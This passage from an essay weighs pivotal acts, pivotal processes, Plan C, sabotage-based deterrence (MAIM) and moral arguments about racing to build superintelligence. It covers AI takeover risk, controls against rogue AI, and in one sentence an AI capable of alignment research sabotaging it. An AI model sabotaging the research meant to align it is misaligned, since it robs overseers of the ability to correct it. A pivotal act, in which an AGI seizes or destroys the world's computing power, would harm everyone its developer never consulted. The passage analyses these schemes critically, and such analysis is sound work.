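Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the reasoning that leads people there, which he had heard from dozens of them:

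1. AGI could kill everyone unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Many people accept (1) and (2) but would never say (3) aloud. A developer that justifies going first by the danger from its rivals has already accepted most of the argument, and it then needs either (3) or some other way to deal with those rivals.

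The act was meant for an AI with one limited task. Its developers would only have to teach it to do this one thing without doing much else, which ought to be easier to specify and check than what is good for humanity. The time gained would go into working out how to build an AI that people could trust with open-ended authority. A pivotal act is therefore an attempt to make waiting possible again by removing the rivals who could take that choice away.

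But *AGI Ruin* also argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes its line "There are no pivotal weak acts." Using language models to improve public debate would be safe, but it wouldn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Keeping the task limited is also hard. If somebody burned the world's GPUs, every government would immediately regard them as enemies, and chip factories would start making replacements. To prevent GPUs from being replaced, the AI would have to hold off armies and monitor factories for years, which comes close to governing the world. Defenders have suggested tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are very hard to eradicate and do almost nothing else. Engineers would presumably then design chips that the machines didn't recognise.

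In the example, stopping all later builders lowers the risk by 14 percentage points. An act that was certain to stop them would be worth trying only if it had less than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the act worked half the time and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would be about 11%. An AI would have to be very reliable to seize or destroy most of the world's computing power with so low a chance of catastrophe, and a developer that can build such an AI has already solved much of the alignment problem.

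### What planning such an act does

Critch accepts the first two steps of the argument but rejects the third. He thinks a laboratory does harm just by intending a pivotal act, years before it could carry one out.

A laboratory's intention to carry out a pivotal act frightens other people. Its employees change jobs and talk, so competitors will learn that it is prepared to break into their property, and they may fear for their own safety if the operation goes wrong. They will also race harder, because the winner would decide who controls the future and whose theory of alignment gets tried.

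In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if learning that the leader plans to shut it down by force raises the rival's enmity from 0.25 to 1, the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 goes from 20% to 80%, although neither team has become less competent. The threat would backfire this way only if rivals believed it, but a laboratory can't easily hide such a plan from competitors while recruiting people to carry it out.

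The plan also harms the laboratory, which has to hire people who can tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to work badly with outsiders and, as the staff grows, to distrust one another. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. He adds in his second essay that a chief executive would have reason to worry about such employees, because someone willing to attack other companies for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and attack this one.

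Critch's last objection is that the argument assumes the laboratory must do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help write and enforce rules. Critch does want someone to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

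Several readers replied that this wasn't a fallacy. One wrote that people who favour pivotal acts know that governments could step in but are much more pessimistic about persuading them, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others pointed out that the world still hasn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though everyone understands plagues and there is little money in the research. AI is harder to understand and enormously profitable. Some thought that acting alone was so much more likely to succeed than getting every major government to agree that it would be the better choice, even after counting all the harm caused by intending to act alone. Critch had listed the drawbacks of one approach without comparing the two.

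That is a fair complaint, but the other side hasn't done the comparison either. The claim that acting alone is far more likely to succeed needs an example of an act that a limited AI could safely perform, and the published examples are deliberately unrealistic. In 2022 the idea that alarming demonstrations would bring in governments was only a prediction. The White House did step in after the attack on Hugging Face, which gives Critch some support, but it obtained voluntary commitments from the companies rather than a halt, which gives the pessimists some support too.

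Another reader questioned step (2). If the first AGI is safe, perhaps it can protect people without shutting anyone down, by producing vaccines quickly, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach agreements. This plan, the third row of the table, gets most of the benefit of a pivotal act without the attack. But the reader noted that a careful project may grow more slowly than careless ones and lose the advantage its defences depend on. Defence may also be harder than attack, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people while a new virus needs to reach only a few.

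### Many hands instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch keeps the goal of a pivotal act but changes who pursues it. He imagines an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to knock out computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He thinks a process is safer because it happens piece by piece and doesn't raise alarm about one group trying to change the whole world, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

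Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. The pulse devices raise similar problems. An engineer in the same discussion suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would need an explosive charge. If so, a false alarm would mean firing something like a missile, possibly into China or Russia.

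The readers also disagreed about whether a superhuman AI could hack the system. One side pointed out that engineers already build computers that are extremely hard to break into, with fixed programs and almost no contact with the outside world. The other answered that a device for recognising rogue AI can't be built that way, because it has to take in a great deal of information from untrusted machines and somebody has to keep updating it as AI changes.

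These replies show that spreading a task among many actors doesn't reduce the power needed to do it, but not that many actors would be as dangerous as one. The same inspection device is less frightening when forty governments have agreed to it and can each check how it works. A pivotal process also gives its participants a chance to notice mistakes early, and it is less prone to the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor with the most mistaken judgment is the one who acts. But each participant can also delay it. The American and Chinese agreement in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would be a pivotal process if the two governments could enforce it on everyone else, but nobody has yet shown that they would agree to it in time.

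A commenter in *pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the idea of pivotal acts. The commenter argues that it creates an artificial gap between pivotal actions and all others and encourages heroics, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Aviation fits this view, since it became safe through thousands of small corrections.

The earlier figures partly support this. Halving the chance of a single later builder gives half the benefit of stopping everyone, so a modest rule on chip sales can be worth having even if it isn't pivotal. The case is weaker when the danger recurs each year. Halving a yearly 40% chance lowers the five-year risk from 77% to 59%, and the risk keeps rising after that. Small measures delay the danger, but something eventually has to end it or make it very small. People could also learn from plane crashes, which may not be possible with superintelligence.

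### How long a lead does Plan C need?

Some people hope to use a lead without attacking anyone. Under Scott Alexander's Plan C, safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and use the time to work on alignment. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) proposes this only in case the world fails to agree on a global pause, which he would much prefer. ("SURA" is his name for the policy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.) He wants the companies to pause at the last moment, because AI systems close to superintelligence could then do much of the alignment research.

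Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives figures that help to show how long the lead would have to be. He estimates the chance that AI takes over under five plans, which differ in how much political will there is. Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, carries a 7% risk. Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, carries 75%. (The letters come from similar lists, but Alexander's Plan C combines several of the middle plans.)

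A plan that depends on a few months' lead lies somewhere between those extremes, depending mainly on how fast the risk falls over the first part of the lead. In the next table, the risk starts at 75% with no lead and falls towards 7% as the lead grows, under three invented assumptions. "Avoidable risk" is the 68-point difference between those two figures.

| Lead spent on alignment | Risk falls by the same proportion each year for ten years | Half the remaining avoidable risk goes every six months | Half goes every two months |
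|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| 2 months | 72% | 61% | 41% |
| 6 months | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 1 year | 59% | 24% | 8% |

The companies would need almost four years to reach 30% under the first assumption, about nine months under the second and about three months under the third. All three estimates probably overstate the benefit of a lead, because Greenblatt's best and worst plans differ in politics and effort as well as in time.

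Someone who supports Plan C has to believe something like the last column, and that belief isn't absurd. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks and months after researchers get an AGI system to study. Greenblatt concludes that people should put most of their effort into improving Plans C and D, which would make little sense if a few months hardly mattered. But nobody has had such a system yet, so the speed of that progress is a guess. An AI that could do alignment research well might also be capable enough to sabotage it.

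The companies may not have a three-month lead. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer, expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than one month. A joint pause would help a great deal, since Chinese companies are half a year or more behind, but the joint lead is only as long as the gap to the nearest company that doesn't join. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all paused and xAI kept going a few weeks behind them, they would have only those few weeks. Alexander has accepted that the safety-minded companies may fail to agree on a pause, in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

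The companies also have to use the time when they get it. One set of technical plans, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. They would have to do this when the most valuable product in history was nearly ready. They would also have to judge when the next company was about to finish, and an error of two months could lose them most or all of their lead.

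Suppose everything goes well. The companies get six months, the optimistic column is right, and they release a system with a 16% risk. They do this at the last possible moment, so a careless company is by design about to finish its own. If that company's system carries a 50% risk and nothing stops it, the total is

16% + 84% × 50% = 58%.

Dealing with the later builder is therefore more urgent under Plan C than in an ordinary race. Within weeks, the new superintelligence would have to stop the careless company, protect everyone from its product or persuade it to give up. CA23 interprets Anthropic's strategy as ending this way, with a gamble on a pivotal act after the company has used up its lead. Anthropic hasn't described its strategy like that, and in 2022 Critch was relieved that no leading laboratory seemed to be planning such an act. But a company that means to release a superintelligence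 just ahead of a dangerous competitor should be able to explain what it expects to happen in the month after the release.

CA23 also gives arguments for this plan, including that it is one of very few that anyone has worked out all the way to lasting safety. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a large share of the good outcomes would probably come through something like Plan C, since a global pause is unlikely. But he doubts that people who stop and raise the alarm do much harm to such a plan. They may well help it on balance, leaving aside whether building on these terms is wrong.

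A comment under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a version that relies more on governments. The leading company would race to build something frightening enough to alarm world leaders, show it to them, and spend its lead on alignment once they were paying attention. This is close to what Critch recommended in place of a pivotal act, and it could also deal with the later builder, since governments can legally close a laboratory. The plan requires the demonstration to frighten leaders into cooperating, but a government that has just seen how powerful a rival's AI is may decide to build its own faster.

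### Sabotage as a deterrent

Any plan to win has to account for how other states will respond when they see it working. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage will sabotage the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

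A state might sabotage a rival's project in steps, beginning with spies and covert tampering, going on to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds poisoning the rival's models and attacking its chip supply. If every government expects this, none makes a serious bid for superintelligence, and no one has to carry out the threat. States might do the same to a project they thought likely to lose control of its AI, since the disaster would affect them too.

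*Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with the pivotal act and with calls for one country to seize a monopoly. The paper denies advocating attacks. It claims to describe capabilities and incentives that states already have, and to suggest how to keep the standoff stable.

If they are right, rushing ahead is more dangerous than it looks. Suppose a bid for superintelligence has a 10% chance of starting a war that the developer considers as bad as the other catastrophes. The total risk of building now, including the risk from a later builder, then rises from 44% to about 50%. Building now would be no better than letting the rival build, even if the rival is certain to do so.

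Deterrence would also weaken premise (2), because the same threat holds back the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that deterrence slows both sides down, unlike a race, which makes them go faster. A country that held back under working deterrence would be waiting, since it could stop a rival from taking the choice away.

Whether such a system would work is much less certain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that it might arise by default but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. An intelligence agency would have to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project, though both look like data centres. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid, and analysts recognise nine out of ten real bids but also wrongly flag one in ten of the other projects. Then only about 32% of the flagged projects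 would be real bids, and a government that sabotaged all of them would mostly be attacking ordinary commercial projects.

The past cases of sabotage that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites are not very encouraging either. The Allies attacked the German nuclear programme during the Second World War, but it was far from producing a bomb anyway. The American and Israeli computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran installed more. American cyberattacks did not prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In all three cases, the stronger side was trying to stop the weaker one. None of them shows that two great powers can hold each other back for years by threatening sabotage, although even a delay might be useful if the two sides were negotiating in the meantime.

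Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that improved defences could leave missiles as the only remaining threat. Better surveillance, much of it using AI, could make covert sabotage impossible, and companies have strong reasons to protect themselves against hackers. A government would then have to choose quickly between starting a war over a data centre and letting its rival finish building superintelligence. Security against theft, which keeps dangerous models away from criminals, would therefore make this kind of deterrence less stable.

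### Pre-emptive and preventive war

People have argued for centuries about when a state may strike first. They usually distinguish pre-emptive war, which responds to an imminent attack, from preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Many lawyers accept pre-emptive war in narrow circumstances, but few accept preventive war.

The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, in a dispute with Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces had burned in American waters in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers take this to require that the attack be imminent and that force be necessary because nothing else would stop it.

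Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption. Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed the straits to Israeli ships, although historians still disagree about whether it meant to attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was not yet running, because it might one day have produced material for a bomb. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn that raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid had led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme, which Iraq pursued with much more determination than the one before.

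Americans discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union while they were still far ahead in atomic bombs. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech, and within days the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. The case for attacking was much like the case for a pivotal act: a hostile dictatorship was building a weapon that could kill millions, the lead would not last, and waiting would make everything harder. The war that supporters of an attack thought inevitable has not come in more than seventy years. We can't tell from one case how large the risk was, and the Cuban missile crisis suggests that it was considerable, but a preventive war would certainly have killed a great many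 people.

A pivotal act fails the first test almost by definition, because it disables everyone's projects, including those that are years from finishing or would never have become dangerous. A strike on one project that was about to release an uncontrollable system would come closer to passing. Even then, the rival's engineers would probably intend no harm, so there would be no visible warning comparable to troops at the border.

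Supporters of early action can reply that imminence is the wrong test for superintelligence, because by the time one is about to act, nobody may be able to stop it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a first strike before an attack is imminent if the enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing it, and would become much more dangerous if left alone. The third condition fits superintelligence well. The first, intent to harm, fits a government that plans to dominate others but not a careless company.

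Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent also makes the decision to act depend much more on forecasts, and the forecasts about Iraq in 2003 were wrong. The American and British governments invaded partly because they thought that if they waited for proof of Iraq's weapons, it would be too late to act, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards.

The test of necessity is easier to apply. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would work, so a developer that wants to disable its rivals has to explain why talks, inspections, defences and a conditional pause would all fail. As of December 2026, no government has seriously tried most of these. Plan C and ordinary racing don't have to pass this test, because building a system isn't an attack, but they affect whether rivals can pass it. A company that stops publishing, restricts access and works on a system just short of superintelligence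 is the nearest thing to an imminent threat that its rivals will ever see. They can't observe that it is spending the time on alignment, so if either side could meet Webster's standard, it might well be the rivals.

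## Whether it is wrong to build what someone else would build

Even if the rival premise is true, it might be wrong for a careful developer to build superintelligence. A government that tortures prisoners can always find another torturer, perhaps a crueller one, and few people think this makes it all right to take the job.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who can't find work after finishing his doctorate. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone with no such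 scruples who would probably push the research harder.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by the good and harm that result, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams argues in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, that this is the wrong answer for George.

He objects partly to utilitarianism's view of responsibility. We ordinarily think that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, but utilitarianism also makes George answerable for the other chemist's research if he could have prevented it. Under this view, what George ought to do depends on what other people want to do. If the other, keener chemist changed careers, George might be free to turn the job down, but as long as that chemist is available, George has to help make weapons.

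Williams also thinks that utilitarianism attacks George's integrity, the connection between his actions and the commitments his life is built around. If George must drop those commitments whenever the utilitarian calculation favors doing so, he becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best result. This objection is separate from the misery George would feel in the job. A utilitarian could include that misery in the calculation, and would probably find that it counted for little against the children and the weapons.

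The rival premise puts a cautious developer in George's position. The more reckless the rival, the stronger the developer's reason to build the thing it fears. That ought to make us suspicious of the reasoning, but integrity doesn't give the developer a very good reason to refuse. People can appeal to integrity to defend whatever they are deeply committed to, and many people at AI companies are deeply committed to building AI, so they could use the same appeal to refuse to stop. And if the rival premise is true, other people might die because the developer kept its integrity.

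### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He notes that it would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else will always take the job. But he thinks acts should be judged by their consequences, and on that view the excuse is surprisingly hard to refute.

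People often confuse the excuse that someone else would build superintelligence anyway with a weaker one, that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover answers that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. Likewise, an engineer who is one of thousands on a project can't dismiss her part as nothing.

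This doesn't answer the older chemist, because someone else will take George's share if George refuses it. Glover looks for other effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful work. His colleagues may come to think a little worse of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He might instead take the job and work as slowly as he can without being sacked, but Glover warns that this requires constant deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of life.

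Some of these effects reinforce themselves. In a run on a currency, each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. Glover calls this a spiral. The founding of one AI laboratory after another looks like a spiral too. A founder may be right that superintelligence is coming anyway but wrong that one more company joining the race makes no difference.

Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. If nobody pays attention to a scientist's opinions, and he has a large family and no other prospects, the consequences may favour taking the job.

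But the excuse that someone else would build it justifies less than people who use it seem to think. Suppose superintelligence would arrive on the same day and with the same risk whether or not a particular company built it. Then the company does neither harm nor good by building it, and the only gains are its own, such as money, prestige and interesting work. A developer can use the excuse to answer the complaint that it made things worse, but to give the rest of us a reason to want it to build, it has to claim that it would do the job better.

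### Doing harm and allowing it

A developer that builds a superintelligence and loses control of it has killed people, whereas one that holds back while a rival does the same has, at worst, allowed the rival to kill them. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm.

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave a case in which the distinction between killing and letting die is very persuasive. We are driving to save five people from a rising tide when we hear of one person in danger somewhere else. We can't save everyone, so we drive on and leave the one to die. Now suppose that the one person is trapped on a narrow road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. Five people live and one dies in both versions, but most people think we may drive on in the first and must stop in the second.

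Williams's other famous case makes the distinction harder to defend. Jim, a traveller in a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as his guest, the privilege of shooting one. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers are begging him to accept. The man Jim would shoot will die either way, so if Jim refuses because killing is different from letting Pedro kill, nineteen more people die. Williams suspects that the utilitarian is right about Jim, though he denies that it's obvious.

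Glover is less patient with refusals like this. He calls the idea behind them the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. He thinks it lets people keep their hands clean while others suffer the consequences. He says we admire those who live by it and then wrongly conclude that whatever they do must be right.

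If the rival is certain to build, the developer resembles Jim, since the same people are in danger either way and going first would reduce the danger. But Jim's bargain is much better, because he can reduce twenty deaths to one, while the developer in the earlier worked example can only reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%.

To see how much this matters, suppose someone thinks causing a death is w times as bad as allowing one. In Jim's place, she would shoot unless w was above 20. In the developer's place, she should build only if the rival's chance of building that year, q, satisfies

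q > 0.2w / (0.5 − 0.1w).

(This counts the developer's own later system, with its 10% risk, as harm it would cause.)

| How bad it is to cause a catastrophe, compared with allowing one | Build only if the rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 1.25 times as bad | 67% |
| 1.5 times as bad | 86% |
| Twice as bad | no possible figure |

So a person can consistently tell Jim to shoot and tell the developer not to build. Philosophers who think the rule against killing is more than one consideration to weigh against others would presumably refuse in even more cases. Jim also has the consent of the people he might kill, while no developer has asked everyone on Earth whether it may take a 30% risk on their behalf.

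### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

In the autumn of 2026, people who broadly agreed about the dangers of AI began arguing in public about whether it is wrong to build what someone else would build. Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*. Alexander, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes SURA as the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

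Alexander applies SURA to actors who are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the alignment problem seriously. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its employees should quit, whether they work on making AI more capable or safer, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. A country that came to share these worries, as the United States might one day, should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to carry on. Irving calls this a strawman, arguing that a sensible company would resume if nobody else stopped.

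Alexander's reasons are mostly strategic. He doubts that the global pause he prefers will happen, and wants to keep Plan C ready as a fallback. A global pause requires public alarm, politicians who understand the problem, and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C requires companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people all quit, he argues, they give up Plan C for a slightly better chance of a pause, and may even make a pause less likely.

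In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of these claims: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing to superintelligence is evil in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz replies that the list isn't complete, so SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false. He also sees some merit in each. He doesn't know whether alignment is hopeless under Plan C, but respects people who think it is. He agrees that advancing AI uses up time, and thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. He isn't a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever good they bring about), but he thinks building something that might kill everyone does look evil by a deontologist's standards.

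He accepts that the world as a whole should push for a pause while preparing for its failure, but this doesn't mean each person has to do both. Some people can work only on the pause while others prepare for Plan C. He also thinks much of what Alexander objects to would help with both plans.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many people stop. If every employee who worried about alignment left, only people who don't worry about it would be left to run the companies, as Alexander reasonably fears. If one in twenty left and told the newspapers why, the companies would hardly change and governments might well take notice. Alexander mainly objects to a rule for everybody, while Mowshowitz mainly defends a few more resignations. Both could be right, but neither has shown how many resignations would be too many.

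### An argument that everyone can use

Buterin's objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* is moral, though he claims only medium confidence in it. Any side in a race can believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that, as the good side, it should hurry. He takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One of them called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. By that standard, racing is like violence, because more computing power speeds up a careless company as much as a careful one.

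This rests on a version of the Golden Rule: treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Buterin suggests that both sides in a typical conflict may have good reason to think they are right. He adds that he sympathizes with the laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that let anyone download their models. Many Americans would put some of those laboratories on the bad side.

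The objection applies even to a developer that is right about being the safest, because less careful developers will follow its reasoning too. Glover is sceptical of arguments like this, since the answer to "What if everyone did that?" depends on what "that" is. The result is terrible if every developer that thinks itself safest speeds up, but it may be good if every developer that really is safest does, since there is only one. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover says that once we describe an act fully enough, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person.

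In practice, though, each developer judges for itself whether it meets the rule, so the good version of the rule turns into the terrible one. Self-defence has the same weakness, because people who start fights often believe they are defending themselves. We allow it anyway, and a court decides afterwards whether the fear was reasonable. After a catastrophe with a superintelligence there may be no court, so outsiders would have to check the developer's reasons beforehand. Buterin's objection is therefore very strong against a developer that relies on its own judgment of itself, but weaker if the developer has convinced people who have nothing to gain.

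Alexander answered that he supports bargains that benefit both sides, but he rejects the idea that we should press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails.

### The second militia

Alexander supported his answer with four comparisons, which Pace quotes in full before offering four of his own.

Alexander thinks both big American parties are vicious, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it, because if all the good people left, bad people would dominate the public square.

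In Pace's first comparison, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, planning to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The government stops the cartels. Should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?

In another comparison, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would end human life. Badistan secretly builds enough to threaten everyone with extinction and seize power from Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and races to do the same first. Goodistan stops Badistan and must decide what to do about Thirdistan. Pace also imagines two rival social networks, FaceSpace and TwitBook, that both kill their users. FaceSpace's founders plan to make it safe once everybody has joined. In the last comparison, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and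 the company's own people are more upstanding.

Two features do most of the work in these stories, and the two writers choose cases that differ in both:

| Comparison | Does taking part endanger bystanders? | Does stopping let the worse side win? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the less bad party | Hardly | Yes, if the candidate drops out |
| Ukraine's defence | Some, near the fighting | Almost certainly |
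| Keeping nuclear weapons | Yes, worldwide | Possibly |
| Staying on Twitter | Hardly | Not if one person leaves |
| The second militia | Yes, across the country | No, the government has stopped the cartels |
| Thirdistan's weapons | Yes, worldwide | No, Goodistan has stopped Badistan |
| FaceSpace | Yes, anyone who joins | Probably, unless someone closes TwitBook |
| The doomsday company | Yes, worldwide | The story doesn't say |

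The election analogy is persuasive because somebody is bound to win. If one of two candidates withdraws in October, the other takes office in January. An AI race has no fixed date, and it could end with nobody building superintelligence for a long time. The Ukraine analogy is persuasive for a similar reason, and because the invasion is already under way. But Ukraine's defence puts few people in other countries at risk. If Ukraine's only weapon had a 30% chance of killing everyone on Earth, far fewer people would want it to keep fighting.

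The Twitter comparison is weaker, since neither feature is really present. One good person doesn't hand anyone victory by leaving or do much harm by staying. Alexander fears that all the good people will leave, and Glover's example of the beans fits that worry better.

Nuclear weapons are Alexander's closest comparison to AI because they endanger everyone. Giving them up is less certain to end badly than he implies. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and no enemy took advantage. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil a few years later, and Russia has since invaded it. But a country can deter enemies with bombs it hopes never to use, whereas a developer takes the risk as soon as it empowers a superintelligence.

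Pace's militia example is persuasive because the coup would endanger everyone in the country and because the government can deal with both groups. But the government defeats the cartels first, so the story no longer includes a threat from a rival. His answer is right for a government that can stop every developer. It is less helpful to a militia that sees the cartels approaching the capital while the government does nothing, and Alexander would say that the careful companies are in this position. The Thirdistan case doesn't address that situation either.

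FaceSpace is a fairer test, since TwitBook is still running. Most of us would refuse to join because joining is deadly and the founders offer only a promise to fix it later. But if every user of TwitBook was sure to die, and FaceSpace had a good record of keeping such promises, the answer would be less clear. The doomsday company sounds worse than the others, mainly because a doomsday device has no other use, whereas developers of superintelligence believe their systems would cure diseases.

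If the rival premise is true, building superintelligence has both features, because it endangers bystanders and holding back lets the worse side win. A closer comparison might be a backfire, which firefighters sometimes light in front of a wildfire so that the wildfire runs out of fuel. The backfire could escape and destroy a village, but we let firefighters light it because they can see the wildfire coming, they have trained to control the smaller fire, and the public has given them the job. We wouldn't let a homeowner light one just because he suspected his neighbour was careless with matches.

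### Employees, companies and states

SURA gives employees, companies and countries the same instruction. But they differ greatly in how easily they can be replaced, so it is consistent to think that one should stop and another should not.

An employee is the easiest to replace. If she quits, the race goes on, so she can't say that leaving would let the worse side win. She can't claim that staying does much good either, unless her replacement would be worse. A worse replacement is more likely in safety work, where the next applicant may care less about safety, than in work on making models more capable, where a slower replacement would if anything be welcome. Alexander's argument for staying is therefore much better for an alignment researcher than for an engineer who makes models more capable. It also assumes that the researcher can object openly. If she has to hide her doubts to keep her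 job, she is close to Glover's scientist who works slowly on purpose.

The way employees leave can also make a difference. Williams thought George's refusal would set no precedent, because his position wasn't public enough. Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might have an enormous effect, but that most people's would not. Jacob Coxon was much less famous than Russell when he left Anthropic in September. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, recalls that he didn't think much of the news at first, and that it became a huge national story because it came after the attack on Hugging Face. A resignation can evidently matter a great deal, but the departing employee can't count on the timing, and the tenth resignation will probably get less attention than the first.

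A company is responsible for far more of the danger, because it decides whether to build the system. But another company can replace it within weeks. If the nearest competitor is about as careful, going first changes little except who gets the profits, and those don't justify putting everyone at risk. If the nearest competitor is much worse, the company has a real argument for going first, but nobody has authorized it to act on the public's behalf, as firefighters are authorized to do.

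A developer can also point to good it does by staying in the race. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but acknowledges that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. These are side effects like Glover's, except that they favour taking the job. They support running a successful AI company more clearly than they support empowering a superintelligence, since a company could presumably keep much of that influence while selling only the models it already had.

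A state is the hardest developer to replace, so a halt by the United States would gain more time than a halt by any company. It could also do more harm, because the rival that eventually overtook the country would be a foreign power. Glover gives the example of a state in a balance of threats that disarms alone because it likes what would happen if everyone disarmed, and is destroyed. He doesn't deny that this would be noble. But a government has a duty to protect its citizens, and can't sacrifice them for its integrity as George might sacrifice his own prospects.

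If a rival would build superintelligence anyway, a state has a better excuse for building it than a company or an employee does. But a state also has more alternatives to building, and it can hardly claim it had no choice until it has tried them. Its authority is also limited. American voters could perhaps consent to a 30% risk of catastrophe for themselves, but the same risk would fall on people in Brazil and Nigeria, who have no vote in American elections.
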